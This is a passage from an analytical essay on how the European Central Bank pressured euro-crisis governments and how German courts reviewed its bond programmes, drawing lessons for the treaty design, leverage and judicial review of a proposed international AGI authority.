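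The founders would also need to settle in advance what happens if they cannot agree, since whoever prefers that outcome has a reason to let the talks fail. If the limits simply lapsed, a government that wanted a race would only have to stall. If everything continued unchanged, the US and China could keep their control of the Council by stalling. A treaty that restricts training could keep its limits in force for two more years but suspend the Council's power to amend it, which would give the founders a reason to negotiate. For a project that builds AGI, the founders could agree to keep the model weights encrypted until new terms were in place. That would put pressure on the US in particular, but only if the encryption was already working before the project had built a model that needed protecting.

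## How the ECB put pressure on elected governments in the euro crisis

A government that can't amend a treaty, or leave it without serious harm, has little bargaining power when the treaty body makes demands. Five euro countries were in this position with the European Central Bank between 2010 and 2015. The treaties don't let the ECB order a government to privatise local services or change how companies set wages, but it could ask for such things because these countries urgently needed loans or bond purchases that it could refuse.

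### How lending and bond buying became a lever

Banks let depositors withdraw their money at any time but lend most of it out for years at a time. If many depositors leave at once, even a healthy bank has to borrow, and in a panic only a central bank will lend enough. Euro-area banks normally borrow against collateral, usually bonds, which the central bank keeps if the bank defaults. A bank that runs out of good enough collateral can ask its national central bank for emergency liquidity assistance (ELA). The national central bank bears the risk of these loans, but the ECB's Governing Council can restrict them by a two-thirds vote if it finds that they interfere with monetary policy.

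A country with its own currency can create the money its banks need. Ireland could not, so if the Council had stopped the loans, the government would have had to find tens of billions of euros elsewhere, let the banks fail or bring back an Irish currency. Braun points out that no other central bank has such power, since no decision by the US Federal Reserve could eject a state from the Union.

The bank could also put pressure on governments through its purchases of their bonds, because it could choose whose bonds to buy and when to stop. The programme began with a standoff in early May 2010, when governments wanted the bank to buy Greek bonds while they were still arguing about a rescue fund. Trichet said publicly on 6 May that the Council had not discussed the idea. The governments then agreed to create the fund, and on 10 May the bank announced that it would buy bonds. Braun sees this as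 a successful defence of the bank's independence against governments acting together. The later cases were more troubling because the bank was dealing with one weak government at a time.

### Ireland, November 2010

Trichet's letter to Lenihan bore the date of Friday, 19 November 2010. The Council had allowed new emergency loans the day before, but Trichet (2010) wrote that it could authorise more only if the Irish government made four commitments in writing:

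1. It would ask the other euro governments for financial support.
2. The request would include a promise of decisive action on the budget, structural reforms and the restructuring of the financial sector, agreed with the European Commission, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the ECB.
3. The government would provide the capital that Irish banks needed, using the rescue money and its own cash reserves.
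4. It would fully guarantee repayment of the emergency loans.

He wanted a response before markets opened the next week, so the government had a weekend to reply. Ireland applied for help two days later and secured €67.5 billion in foreign loans, according to the BBC's *ECB publishes secret Irish bailout letters*.

The last two demands concerned the banks' ability to repay. The request for a rescue did too, though less directly, because a government that could no longer borrow on the markets could hardly support its banks. The structural reforms are harder to justify on this basis, because they might have helped the economy over ten years but could not have made a bank solvent within days.

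The ECB also influenced who paid for the banks' losses. In late 2011 it opposed imposing losses on the holders of Anglo Irish Bank's remaining senior bonds. In its *Irish letters*, the ECB argues that imposing those losses would have saved only €3 to €4 billion while endangering a €24 billion effort to rebuild the other banks' capital. The advice may have been sound, but it favoured bondholders over Irish taxpayers, and Majone's argument for independent agencies does not cover such choices.

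### Italy and Spain, August 2011

In the summer of 2011 investors began to doubt whether Italy and Spain would repay their debts, and both governments' borrowing costs rose sharply. On 5 August Jean-Claude Trichet, the ECB's president, wrote to each country's prime minister. Mario Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy and due to succeed Trichet, co-signed the letter to Italy's prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi.

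The Italian letter was very specific. Trichet and Draghi wanted a deficit of 1% of GDP by 2012, a later retirement age for women in the private sector and lower public-sector employment costs, if necessary through pay cuts (MNI, 2011). They also suggested abolishing or merging some layers of local government. The English text in Il Diario del Lavoro also includes large-scale privatisation of local services and more wage bargaining at individual firms. They wanted the government to act first by decree and parliament to ratify the measures by the end of September.

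The letter did not offer to buy Italian bonds in return. But two days later the ECB's Governing Council publicly called swift reform by Italy and Spain "essential", and the next day the bank started buying both countries' bonds. Neither government had yet carried out the reforms, and the ECB kept its influence over them because it could stop buying at any time. Braun reports that it purportedly did so for a while when Berlusconi did not deliver the reforms, and that the resulting rise in borrowing costs helped to push him out of office in November. Mario Monti, an unelected economist, replaced him. Berlusconi had also lost his majority in parliament, so it is hard to tell how much difference the ECB made.

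The letter to Spain's prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, covered the labour market, the public finances and competition. Zapatero (2011) replied the next day, promising new budget measures worth more than 0.5% of GDP and asking the bank to buy enough Spanish debt to calm the markets. He also told Trichet that, on a bill still before parliament, the government would support any amendment that gave company-level wage agreements more weight. Members of parliament debated those amendments without knowing that he had already given the ECB this assurance.

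### Cyprus, March 2013

Cyprus's second-largest bank, Laiki, had lost heavily on Greek debt and relied on emergency loans since October 2011. The Central Bank of Cyprus's *Rescue Programme for Laiki Bank* (2013) gives the dates. In January 2013 the ECB extended the deadline for the loans to 21 March, after the February presidential election. On 16 March the euro-area finance ministers agreed on a rescue that would take a share of every deposit in Cyprus, including those of small savers. Parliament rejected it on 19 March with no votes in favour.

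Two days later the ECB issued a public ultimatum in its *Governing Council decision on Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (2013). The loans would continue until Monday 25 March. After that, the Council would consider them only if Cyprus had a rescue programme that made its banks solvent. The threat was serious because, if Laiki had collapsed, the state would have owed its insured depositors €6.4 billion, and the deposit insurance fund held €125 million. The government reached a deal on 25 March.

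The parliamentary vote still changed the deal. The new terms spared deposits below €100,000, but closed Laiki and imposed heavy losses on larger depositors instead.

The January extension shows how hard it is for a central bank to stay out of politics in such a crisis, since cutting the loans before the election would also have been a political act. The Cypriot central bank says the lenders held back to avoid being accused of interfering in the election. Athanasios Orphanides, its governor until 2012, argues in a paper summarised in an IMFS (2014) press release that electoral considerations kept the loans going and that the delay greatly increased the cost to Cypriots. Both sides had reputations to protect, since Laiki's emergency borrowing began under Orphanides and grew under his successor, but they agree that the election affected the timing.

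### Greece, June 2015

In January 2015, Greek voters elected a government led by the left-wing Syriza party, which had promised to renegotiate the country's rescue. Ten days later, the ECB stopped accepting Greek government bonds as collateral for its normal loans, which left Greek banks much more dependent on emergency liquidity assistance (ELA). Braun notes that the Governing Council was reportedly almost evenly split on the decision, and that the voting rota happened to exclude the governors from Greece, Cyprus, Ireland and France that month.

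For months depositors withdrew money from Greek banks, and the Council kept raising the ceiling on the emergency loans that replaced it. Then talks with the creditors broke down, and Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras called a referendum on their terms for 5 July. On 28 June the Council left the ceiling unchanged (ECB, *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level*, 2015).

The Council did not withdraw any loans, but money was still leaving the banks, and under a fixed ceiling they would soon run out. The government closed the banks that day. About 61% of voters rejected the creditors' terms anyway. The day after the vote, the Council kept the ceiling and told the Bank of Greece to value the banks' collateral less generously. The government accepted a new rescue programme a week after the referendum, and the Council raised the ceiling on 16 July. Braun thinks that a few more days' delay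 would probably have forced Greece out of the euro. With the banks closed, the government had very little time to act on the referendum result.

### How long the public waited

| Country | The ECB's demand or decision | When the public saw it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 19 November 2010 | 6 November 2014 | Official release |
| Italy | 5 August 2011 | 29 September 2011 | Leak to the press |
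| Spain | 5 August 2011 | November 2013 | Zapatero's memoirs |
| Cyprus | 21 March 2013 | The same day | Press release |
| Greece | 28 June 2015 | The same day | Press release |

Spain changed its constitution in September 2011 and held a general election that November, while the ECB's letter was still secret. A Spanish lawyer suspected that the ECB had asked for the constitutional change, which limited public debt, and requested the letter. The bank refused, and he complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman, Nikiforos Diamandouros, read the letter and accepted in July 2012 that publishing it in 2011 could have exposed Spain to speculators. He also noted that the ECB's access rules did not allow citizens' interest in knowing to outweigh this risk. But his decision records that he obtained Draghi's permission to tell the lawyer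 that the letter did not suggest changing the constitution. This was a sensible compromise, though it came nine months after the change. The ECB published the letter only in December 2014.

The Irish letter took longer to emerge. People knew of it from press accounts so vague that the economist Karl Whelan inferred the wrong date, 12 November, as he explained in *The ECB’s Secret Letter to Ireland*. The journalist Gavin Sheridan asked the ECB for the letter in December 2011 and appealed when the bank refused. TheStory.ie's *Ombudsman commences review of ECB refusal to release bailout letter* (2013) reported that the Irish finance department had refused too.

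Emily O'Reilly, the next Ombudsman, asked for the letter's release, but the Governing Council declined in March 2014, three months after Ireland had left its rescue programme. It agreed in November. Draghi (2014), in *Follow-up to European Ombudsman's proposal for a friendly solution*, gave the health of Irish banks and the state's renewed access to cheap borrowing as the reasons. O'Reilly welcomed the decision but thought it should have come much earlier (EU Reporter's *Ombudsman welcomes ECB decision to release 'Irish ECB letter'* (2014)). The Ombudsman has no power to annul the bank's decisions, so she could not have ordered the release. Her persistence probably mattered, but the Council still chose to release the letter at a time when it could no longer do much harm.

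The Council's minutes normally stay secret for 30 years, but in October 2014 the New York Times quoted from leaked minutes on Cyprus. They showed Jens Weidmann, the head of the Bundesbank, challenging the value of Laiki's collateral, according to The Irish Times' *European Central Bank minutes leaked in first security breach* (2014).

### The ECB's defence

The ECB's first argument is that the law left it little choice. The law bars it from financing governments and bars central banks from keeping insolvent banks in business. By November 2010 the euro area's central banks had lent Irish banks about €140 billion, or 85% of Irish GDP. This was around a quarter of the ECB's total lending, although Ireland held less than 1% of the ECB's capital.

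These figures make a good case for limiting the loans and asking who would repay them, but a weaker one for the bank's other demands. No law required the bank to seek privatisation in Italy in return for buying bonds. A defender could justify asking for a credible budget on the grounds that buying the bonds of a government that refused to reform would come close to financing it, and would let politicians put off hard decisions. That reasoning hardly justifies a list of demands that extended to the number of Italian provinces.

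The solvency rule was also more flexible than it sounds. In Financial Mirror's *ELA plays stabilizing role and prevents disorderly default of the state* (2013), the Central Bank of Cyprus explained that the country's two big banks stopped counting as solvent for ELA when parliament rejected the rescue. This has some logic, because the state could not support the banks without rescue money, but it made a legal test that looks like accounting depend on a parliamentary vote. The European Parliament complained that the ECB switched between two ideas of solvency, one based on a bank's current capital and the other on its future prospects.

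The ECB has also described its own role inconsistently. In its *Statement on New York Times articles* (2014), it insisted that it "neither provides nor approves" emergency loans and had relied on the Cypriot central bank's assurance that Laiki was solvent. Yet in 2010 Trichet had told Lenihan what the Council needed before it could "authorise" more of these loans. The New York Times' *Europe's Central Bank Defies Its Own Rules in Cyprus Bailout* (2014) reported an email in which Benoît Cœuré, a member of the Executive Board, proposed that Cyprus value Laiki's collateral less strictly than usual. Although the Council formally only declines to object to emergency loans, its members sometimes shaped the terms.

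Strong evidence supports a second argument, that Ireland's own mistakes drove it into the rescue. The Irish parliament's inquiry found that the financial regulator took no enforcement action against any bank for breaking prudential rules between 2000 and 2008 (Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis, *Findings and Recommendations*). In September 2008 the government guaranteed bank debts worth about twice the country's GDP. The guarantee lasted two years and encouraged banks to take loans that fell due just before it expired. By then, investors doubted that either the banks or the state could repay them. Irish officials held weeks of informal talks with the future lenders before the government applied for the rescue (Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis, *Ireland and the Troika Programme*).

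Ireland would therefore probably have needed a rescue even without the letter. But the ECB (2014) went further and denied that the letter had pushed Ireland into the programme, and Draghi said the decision had been the government's own. The inquiry disagreed and found that the letter had played a pivotal role (The Irish Times, *European Central Bank sharply criticised in report*). Even a government that expects to ask for help soon can lose a great deal if it has to ask within days, because it can no longer hold out for better terms.

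The ECB declined to take part in the inquiry, saying that it answers to the European Parliament, although the committee knew of nothing that prevented it from appearing. Trichet took questions from the committee's members in April 2015, but only at a public event outside the formal hearings.

In the bank's defence, Braun also argues that politicians were glad to leave the "dirty work" to unelected officials. Some evidence supports this. The Irish finance department also kept the letter secret, and Zapatero, who later published his, still defended having hidden it at the time. Governments had also failed to build a rescue system before the crisis, so the ECB had to choose between making demands and lending without any. This largely excuses the individuals involved, but it makes the accountability problem worse, because voters who disliked the cuts could not tell whether to blame the government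 or the bank, and each could blame the other.

### Braun's remedy and the reforms that followed

Braun concludes that such pressure is "firmly built into" the design of the euro. The ECB controls money for the whole euro area, which has no single treasury, so a more tactful ECB president would have faced the same choices.

Braun mainly proposed that any letter setting conditions for monetary support be public, and that the president of the Eurogroup and the European Parliament co-sign it. The Eurogroup is the informal group of euro-area finance ministers. He also wanted the ECB to stop negotiating rescue terms and to take over emergency lending to large banks, so that one institution would clearly be responsible.

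Co-signature would at least make elected politicians take responsibility for the demands. It would do less for the country receiving them. In 2010 the finance ministers in the Eurogroup mostly represented countries that would be lending to Ireland, and Irish members held only a small share of the European Parliament's seats. Braun himself calls the Eurogroup unaccountable at European level and would make it a formal body before giving it this role.

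Publication can also set off a bank run. The ECB could give Cyprus a public ultimatum because the country's banks were already shut. If Trichet had published his letter on that Friday in 2010, Irish depositors might have emptied the banks on Monday. A safer rule would require the ECB to show the letter to a committee of the national parliament at once, but let it delay publication for a fixed period, perhaps three months.

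Reforms since then have mostly moved the demands out of private letters. In 2012 the ECB announced a bond-buying scheme, the one behind Draghi's "whatever it takes" promise, for countries that had first agreed a programme with the governments' rescue fund. Finance ministers would therefore set the conditions in a published agreement. The bank published its ELA procedures in 2013 and later let national central banks disclose their emergency loans. Since 2014 it has supervised the largest banks itself, so it can no longer say it relied on someone else's judgment of their solvency. But under the 2017 rules on emergency lending, national central banks still make the loans and the Governing Council can still object to them.

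The bond-buying backstop that the ECB created in July 2022, the Transmission Protection Instrument, does not require a rescue programme. The bank may buy a country's bonds if its borrowing costs rise more than its economic condition warrants. The Council considers four published criteria:

- The government has not ignored EU recommendations to correct an excessive deficit.
- It has not ignored EU recommendations to correct severe economic imbalances.
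- Its debt is on a sustainable path.
- It is keeping the commitments it made in return for EU recovery money and following the Commission's budget advice.

This is a clear improvement on the letters of 2011. Governments know the conditions in advance, and elected ministers help to decide whether a country has broken the deficit rules. However, the criteria only inform the Governing Council's decision, so a country that meets them all still has no right to help. The Council must also judge whether a rise in borrowing costs is warranted. Suppose that Italians elected a government that promised much higher spending, and investors sold Italian bonds the next morning. The ECB would have to decide whether the investors were panicking or reacting reasonably to the spending plans, and its decision could determine whether the government could carry out those plans.

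### Access to AI as a lever

An authority that controlled access to AGI or to the chips that run it could put the same kind of pressure on governments. Plans to exclude rule-breakers from chips or AI services are meant to create some of this pressure. The euro crisis suggests that the authority's demands may spread to matters its founders never had in mind.

The authority's leverage would depend first on how quickly a cut-off would hurt. Chips that a country already owns keep working for years, so a refusal to sell it more would do gradual damage and leave time to negotiate. An AGI that runs in someone else's data centre could stop within the hour. If hospitals, tax offices and power grids relied on it, the government would be almost as exposed as Ireland was. A government would also be exposed if its chips needed regular licence renewals, an idea Scher and colleagues raise for holding the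 superpowers to their treaty. As with emergency loans, the authority could make new demands each time a licence came up for renewal.

A threat to cut off access is weaker when members have alternatives. Ireland could not get euros from anyone else, whereas a country that lost access to the best AI might manage with an older model or another supplier. But the more an authority succeeded in its main job of preventing rival AGI projects, the fewer alternatives its members would have and the more power it would have over them.

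The ECB also stood to lose a lot if it carried out its threats. It had €140 billion at stake in Ireland, and a Greek exit could have started bank runs in Portugal or Italy. This is probably why the Council repeatedly held back. An AGI authority could cut off Portugal with almost no harm to itself, so its threats against small countries would be more believable. It would have to be far more careful with the Netherlands, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips, or with any country that hosted its data centres.

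Vague standards would also give the authority more leverage. "Safe" is at least as vague as "solvent", and an authority could keep finding a country's safeguards inadequate until its government gave way on something else. To prevent this, the treaty could limit the authority to demands that would fix the problem for which it was withholding access. If thieves had copied a model from a Brazilian data centre, the authority could insist on better security there, but not on changes to Brazil's tax law. Under such a rule, the ECB could have asked Ireland for bank capital and a guarantee, but structural reforms would have been a matter for the governments lending the money. Some cases would remain difficult, since a demand that Brazil monitor its AI researchers would clearly relate to safety but still be a serious political choice.

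An AGI authority would also have a weaker reason for secrecy. The ECB could argue that publishing its letters would start a bank run, but publishing an AGI authority's demands would not cause a similar run on data centres. Details of a security flaw might need to stay secret until engineers had fixed it, but the demand itself could go to the national parliament on the day the government received it. Existing access could continue for perhaps sixty days unless the danger was immediate.

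## How German judges tested the limits of the ECB's mandate

Some Germans who thought the ECB was too generous to indebted governments complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe. The court let the first bond-buying scheme stand in 2016. In May 2020 it held that the bank had acted ultra vires, or beyond its legal powers, in adopting the second scheme, and that the EU's Court of Justice had exceeded its own powers by approving it.

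### Why a German voter can sue over monetary policy

Article 38 of the German constitution guarantees the right to vote for the Bundestag, the main chamber of parliament. In its judgment on the second scheme, the German Federal Constitutional Court (2020) held that this right also means citizens may be subject only to public authority that they can legitimate and influence. If parliament had no important powers left, voting for it would give citizens little influence.

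The ECB gets its powers from the EU treaties, which the Bundestag approved, so those powers trace back to German voters. If an EU body uses a power that the treaties do not contain, no German parliament has agreed to it. For the same reason, the court says that Germany may not let the EU decide how far its own powers extend.

Citizens cannot sue the ECB in Karlsruhe because it is not a German authority, so they sue the German government and the Bundestag for failing to act against it. More than 1,700 people brought one of the complaints against the second scheme. Wendel (2020) writes in *Paradoxes of Ultra-Vires Review* that more or less the same group of conservative and right-wing politicians and economists brought the cases against both schemes.

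In principle, the complainants can succeed only if the EU body has manifestly exceeded its powers in a way that significantly shifts power away from the member states. The German judges must first put the question to the Court of Justice. They must then accept its answer, even if there are good arguments against it, unless the answer is objectively arbitrary.

Suing a government for inaction makes sense only if it could have acted, and the treaties forbid governments to influence the ECB. The court replies that the bank's independence covers how it uses its powers, not how far they extend. This distinction is sound, because otherwise the bank could set its own mandate. But the government can still do little beyond telling the bank its legal view or suing it before the Court of Justice. In 2014, two of the German judges argued that the constitution gave no sufficient basis for hearing such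 complaints.

### The scheme the bank never used

The first case concerned Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), the scheme behind Draghi's "whatever it takes" promise. It allowed the ECB to buy unlimited amounts of a country's bonds with one to three years left to run, but the ECB never used it.

The complainants argued that the bank was making economic policy, which the treaties mostly leave to national governments. In January 2014 the German court expressed serious doubts about the scheme and referred a case to the Court of Justice for the first time. Böttner (2021) notes in *The First Ever Ultra Vires Judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court* that the reference read more like a set of findings than a question.

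In June 2015 the Court of Justice approved the scheme in *Gauweiler*, a judgment named after one of the complainants. The court classified OMT as monetary policy because of its aim and tools, and treated its effects on the wider economy as indirect. But it required the purchases to be proportionate and to leave governments a reason to keep their budgets sound.

A second dispute was about the ban on financing governments. The ECB may not buy bonds directly from a government, but it may buy them from investors. The difference would vanish if investors knew that the ECB would take a new bond off their hands the next morning, because they would then be mere middlemen. The Court of Justice therefore required safeguards that keep investors uncertain. In June 2016 the German court accepted the ruling and let the Bundesbank take part in OMT on six conditions:

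- The ECB does not announce purchases in advance.
- It limits their volume from the start.
- It waits for a minimum period after a government issues a bond.
- It buys only from countries that can still borrow on the markets.
- It holds bonds until they fall due only in exceptional cases.
- It stops buying, and sells what it holds, once the purchases are no longer necessary.

Both courts could be content with this outcome, since the Court of Justice's interpretation had prevailed and the German judges had kept their right to check it. But the German judges also complained that the Court of Justice had accepted the ECB's stated aims without testing them, a complaint they returned to four years later.

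### What the judges faulted in 2020

In January 2015 the ECB announced the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP) to bring inflation back up to its target. Unlike OMT, the PSPP set no reform conditions, and the bank spread the purchases across the euro countries roughly in proportion to their shares in its capital. By November 2019 the ECB and the national central banks had bought almost €2.1 trillion of bonds under the programme.

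The German court referred this case too, and the Court of Justice approved the programme in December 2018 in its *Weiss* judgment. It reasoned mainly that a central bank raises inflation by making credit cheaper, which also helps governments to borrow. If every foreseeable effect of this kind turned a measure into economic policy, the bank could not do its job. The Court of Justice then asked whether the purchases were suitable for raising inflation and went no further than necessary. Because these questions were technical, it gave the bank broad discretion and looked only for manifest errors.

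On 5 May 2020 the German court, by seven votes to one, refused to follow *Weiss*. When German courts test proportionality, they also weigh a measure's benefits against its harms. The judges found that the Court of Justice had done this only for the risk of losses on the bonds, and not for the effects on savings, pensions and house prices, or the danger that cheap credit would keep failing companies alive and let governments put off reforms. In their view, the Court's approach would let the ECB do almost anything as long as it named a monetary aim and used a permitted tool. The judges called the reasoning "simply not comprehensible" and concluded that this part of *Weiss* did not bind them.

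The judges then examined the ECB's decisions for themselves. The only fault they found was the lack of any sign that the bank had weighed its monetary aim against the economic effects.

| Question | Court of Justice, 2018 | German court, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Was raising inflation a legitimate aim? | Yes | Yes |
| Had the ECB weighed the economic effects? | Yes, sufficiently | It had not shown that it had |
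| Was the programme forbidden state financing? | No | No manifest violation |
| Did sharing losses threaten national budgets? | Hypothetical, so no ruling | Not under the existing rules |

The German Federal Constitutional Court said that without the ECB's own assessment, it could not tell whether the programme's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. It added in its press release, *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), that the judgment did not cover the ECB's measures in the coronavirus crisis.

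The German court also reasoned that because voters have little control over an independent central bank, judges must police the limits of its mandate more strictly. Defenders of such banks usually argue the opposite, that courts should defer to them because their work is technical. The court's reasoning is persuasive as a case for enforcing the limits, but it does not justify second-guessing decisions within them, and a proportionality test makes it hard for judges to do one without the other.

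It is debatable whether the ECB had failed to consider the costs. The Court of Justice had pointed to published accounts of Governing Council meetings, which discussed side effects, including those on government budgets, but the German judges wanted to see the costs weighed against the benefits. The bank could have explained itself at the hearing in Karlsruhe in July 2019, but it chose not to attend.

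The court ordered the Bundesbank to stop buying bonds under the programme after three months and plan to sell those it held, unless by then the Governing Council had adopted a new decision showing that the programme's effects were not disproportionate. Germany held about 27% of the key that determined each country's share (Bobić and Dawson, 2020, *Making sense of the “incomprehensible”*), so its departure could have seriously damaged the programme.

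### How eight documents settled the matter

The ECB could hardly send its reasons directly to the German Constitutional Court, because that would have suggested that a national court could give it orders. Instead, the Governing Council discussed the benefits and side effects of its purchases at its ordinary meeting in early June 2020. The published account recorded broad agreement that the benefits had clearly outweighed the side effects. On 24 June the Council also allowed the Bundesbank to give confidential papers to the German government, which could show them to the Bundestag.

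The finance ministry received the papers on 26 June and sent eight confidential documents to the Bundestag the same day, with a letter saying the bank had met the court's demands. Members could read them that weekend in the Bundestag's Secret Records Office, and officials declassified several of them that Monday. On 2 July a large majority voted that the ECB's assessment was sufficient. A few members objected that the papers were in English and partly secret. The government said it had spent several weeks on its review, which the court later found plausible, but most members had less than a week with the documents.

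Bündnis Bürgerwille, a campaign group that backed the complaint, predicted in *Successful constitutional complaint against the public sector purchase program (PSPP)* that the ECB would struggle to produce a convincing justification. The group did not anticipate how willing the government and the Bundestag would be to be convinced. Neither wanted the Bundesbank to leave the programme.

The complainants went back to court after the government and the Bundestag did not give them the secret papers they had asked to see. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021) dismissed their applications. The judges reasoned that an enforcement order could not deal with steps taken after the original judgment, and that in any case the government and the Bundestag had clearly taken some action. They expressly left open whether the ECB's assessment was good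 enough. They also did not decide whether the complainants had a right to the documents, so anyone who wanted an answer to either question would have to bring a new case.

The court had held that the bank's reasons were essential to judging whether it had stayed within its mandate, but it checked only that the other institutions had looked at some reasons. This restraint was probably wise, because a stricter approach would have reopened the conflict with the Court of Justice. It also meant that much of the benefit of the 2020 judgment depended on the good faith of politicians who wanted the matter closed.

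In June 2021 the European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany over the judgment, which it called a "serious precedent" for other countries' courts (DW, *EU launches infringement proceedings against Germany*). It closed the case on 2 December, after the German government formally recognised the primacy of EU law and the authority of the Court of Justice (Bloomberg, *EU Makes Peace With Germany After Top Court Attacked Bloc’s Law*). But this commitment could not bind the constitutional court, which is independent of the government.

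The court has so far avoided a repeat. In 2022 the German Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints about the EU's pandemic recovery fund. In *Egenberger*, decided in 2025, the complainant attacked another judgment of the Court of Justice as ultra vires. The German judges partly upheld the complaint against a German labour court's ruling but did not openly defy the Court of Justice, according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website. Some scholars now think the ultra vires doctrine is again becoming a tool only for emergencies. Verfassungsblog's *No Elegy for Ultra Vires* (2026) argues for keeping the doctrine and giving it a firmer institutional form.

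### A victory for voters or a dangerous precedent

The judgment's supporters can point to its results. The ECB publicly explained its reasoning within two months, the Bundestag held hearings and debates on monetary policy, and its members read papers the bank had kept secret. No other court had obtained as much from the bank. Bobić and Dawson, who criticise parts of the judgment, saw early signs that the ECB might make this kind of weighing a more thorough part of its decisions.

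Wendel mentions, however, that the bank had already carried out the assessment whose main points it published. If so, the judgment changed what outsiders could see more than it changed the bank's conduct. It still had value because, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires, the bank had to explain its conduct and faced a possible consequence, the loss of the Bundesbank's participation. The European Parliament cannot threaten as much in a hearing.

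The legal reasoning is harder to defend. Wendel mainly objects that, under the treaties, proportionality governs how the EU exercises a power, not whether it has the power. A police officer who uses too much force during a lawful arrest has broken the law but still had the power to make arrests. The German court treated poor reasoning as a lack of power, which led to the odd result that the ECB could bring the same purchases within its mandate by explaining them better.

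The court also had trouble meeting its own standard. Böttner reports that most scholars had agreed with *Weiss*, which makes the ruling hard to call arbitrary. The judges answered that a breach can be manifest even if finding it takes careful analysis. That may be right in some cases, but it weakens the requirement that was supposed to make these findings rare. The judges could also have taken the gentler step of referring the case a second time, which would have let them put their specific objections to the Court of Justice. Giegerich (2021) notes that they did not even consider this.

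A German court answers to the German constitution, but ECB policy affects the whole euro area. Critics, including one writing for Just Money, thought the judgment disguised German dominance as democracy. The criticism has some merit, since most of the effects the judges listed were harms, notably to German savers, and an unemployed Spaniard might have weighed the effects differently. But Spanish courts could in principle ask similar questions, and the German judges were complaining partly that no European court was willing to ask them.

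The most serious worry is that other national courts will imitate the German one. Böttner notes that the German court was not the first national court to refuse to apply an EU act, but its prestige made the precedent dangerous. In October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which the governing party had filled with its own appointees, declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution. The Polish government was already fighting the EU over Poland's courts and would probably have found a way to resist without the German precedent. Still, it is harder to tell one government that EU rulings are binding when a respected court elsewhere has just ignored one. The Commission took Poland to court as well, and that case reached judgment at the Court of Justice in December 2025, published in the German law journal EuGRZ (2025).

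On balance, the German judges were right to want the costs and benefits in writing, and the Court of Justice should have demanded them in *Weiss*. But the judges gained little compared with the damage that a German withdrawal, or a series of similar judgments, could have done. The treaties give monetary policy to an independent bank and economic policy mostly to governments, as though the two could be cleanly separated. Bobić and Dawson trace much of the trouble to this division, which no court can repair by interpretation.

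### Two final interpreters

Riedl (2025), in *National Limits, European Claims*, asks who should have the final say on the limits of the EU's powers. The Court of Justice holds that it must, because EU law would otherwise mean something different in each country. The German court holds that the EU has only the powers that member states gave it, so a German court must be able to check whether Germany gave them. Both positions are consistent, and the German judges acknowledged the force of each. Common rules would break down if any country could decide for itself, but if none could, the EU's institutions could in effect amend the treaties by interpreting them.

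An AGI authority would face the same problem. Suppose its treaty lets it suspend dangerous training runs, and it suspends one in Brazil because the model would put millions of people out of work. It argues that its aim is safety, since mass unemployment could lead to unrest and war, and that the treaty expressly allows suspensions. The order would pass a test that looked only at the stated aim and the tool, as the Court of Justice did when it classified the ECB's purchases. Brazilians could reasonably object that they had agreed to a safety body and that it was now setting their employment policy.

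If the authority's own tribunal alone could interpret the treaty, as Christoph seems to intend for the IAIGO, the treaty would mean the same thing everywhere. But judges who owe their posts to the treaty may be inclined to interpret the authority's powers broadly, and the members could correct them only by amending the treaty, which might take decades.

National courts would give voters a protector closer to home. Treaties often grant international bodies immunity from national courts, but a court could still rule against its own government, as the German one did. However, each government would have a reason to hope for a ruling that freed its own developers. Chinese courts do not act independently of the Communist Party, so in China the government would have the last word. A mistake could also be permanent, because nobody can untrain a model that thieves have already copied, whereas the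 Bundesbank could have resumed its purchases after leaving.

The US–China coalition has no court, so the meaning of a disputed clause would depend on what each government was willing to risk. Europe has also gone decades without settling which court has the final say, and the threat from Germany's Constitutional Court may even have encouraged the Court of Justice to insist on safeguards in *Gauweiler*. But this arrangement worked because all sides wanted the euro to survive and no court pressed its view as far as it could. The US and China would have far less reason to trust each other's restraint.

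A treaty could preserve the kind of scrutiny German judges applied to the ECB without giving any one country's court a veto. A national court that thought the authority had exceeded its powers would have to refer the question to the tribunal and state its objections, and the tribunal would have to answer each of them. Judges from the members' highest courts could sit with the tribunal's own judges on the final appeal. If they upheld a broad reading of the treaty that many members had not expected, the reading would lapse unless member governments confirmed it by recorded vote within a year. A suspension would stay in force during the dispute, but only up to a fixed limit, because otherwise the authority could halt a training run for years even if it eventually lost the case.

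### Reviewing technical and secret evidence

The judges who reviewed the ECB's bond purchases had to decide how far to trust experts. The Court of Justice mostly checked for obvious mistakes, while the German court wanted the bank to show how it had weighed costs and benefits. Neither court tried to work out the right volume of purchases. Similarly, a tribunal reviewing an AGI authority should not try to decide how much computing power is safe, but it can check whether the authority pursued the treaty's aim, considered milder measures, weighed the costs and had evidence for its claims.

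The redrafted clause on halting training already requires written reasons, but the authority should have to write them before it acts, or within a few days in an emergency. The ECB's discussion in June 2020 came more than five years after the programme began, when the bank had a strong incentive to conclude that it had been right. Earlier papers would be better evidence, but some stayed secret, so the complainants could not read them.

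Secrecy would be a bigger problem for an AGI authority. A report showing that a model can help design a pathogen might help somebody design one, so the authority could not publish it, and a developer could not answer evidence it had never seen. British courts use security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, to represent people in closed national security hearings. A tribunal could do the same for developers and host countries, and publish a summary of the evidence with the dangerous details removed. Special advocates usually cannot discuss the secret material with the person they represent after seeing it, but the complainants in Karlsruhe had nobody who could read the documents on their behalf.

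The tribunal could check the authority's evidence more easily than the judges who reviewed the ECB could check the bank's, because nobody can rerun the European economy without the bond purchases. The tribunal could appoint its own experts, give them secure access to the model and have them repeat the authority's tests. If they could not reproduce the alarming result, the authority would have to explain why. The judges would still have to use their judgement to decide whether the danger justified stopping the work.

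## How parliaments and auditors question the ECB's banking supervisors

Unlike courts, parliaments and auditors can ask whether a decision was wise, and they do not have to wait for a complaint. They have better tools for questioning the ECB's banking supervision than its interest rate decisions.

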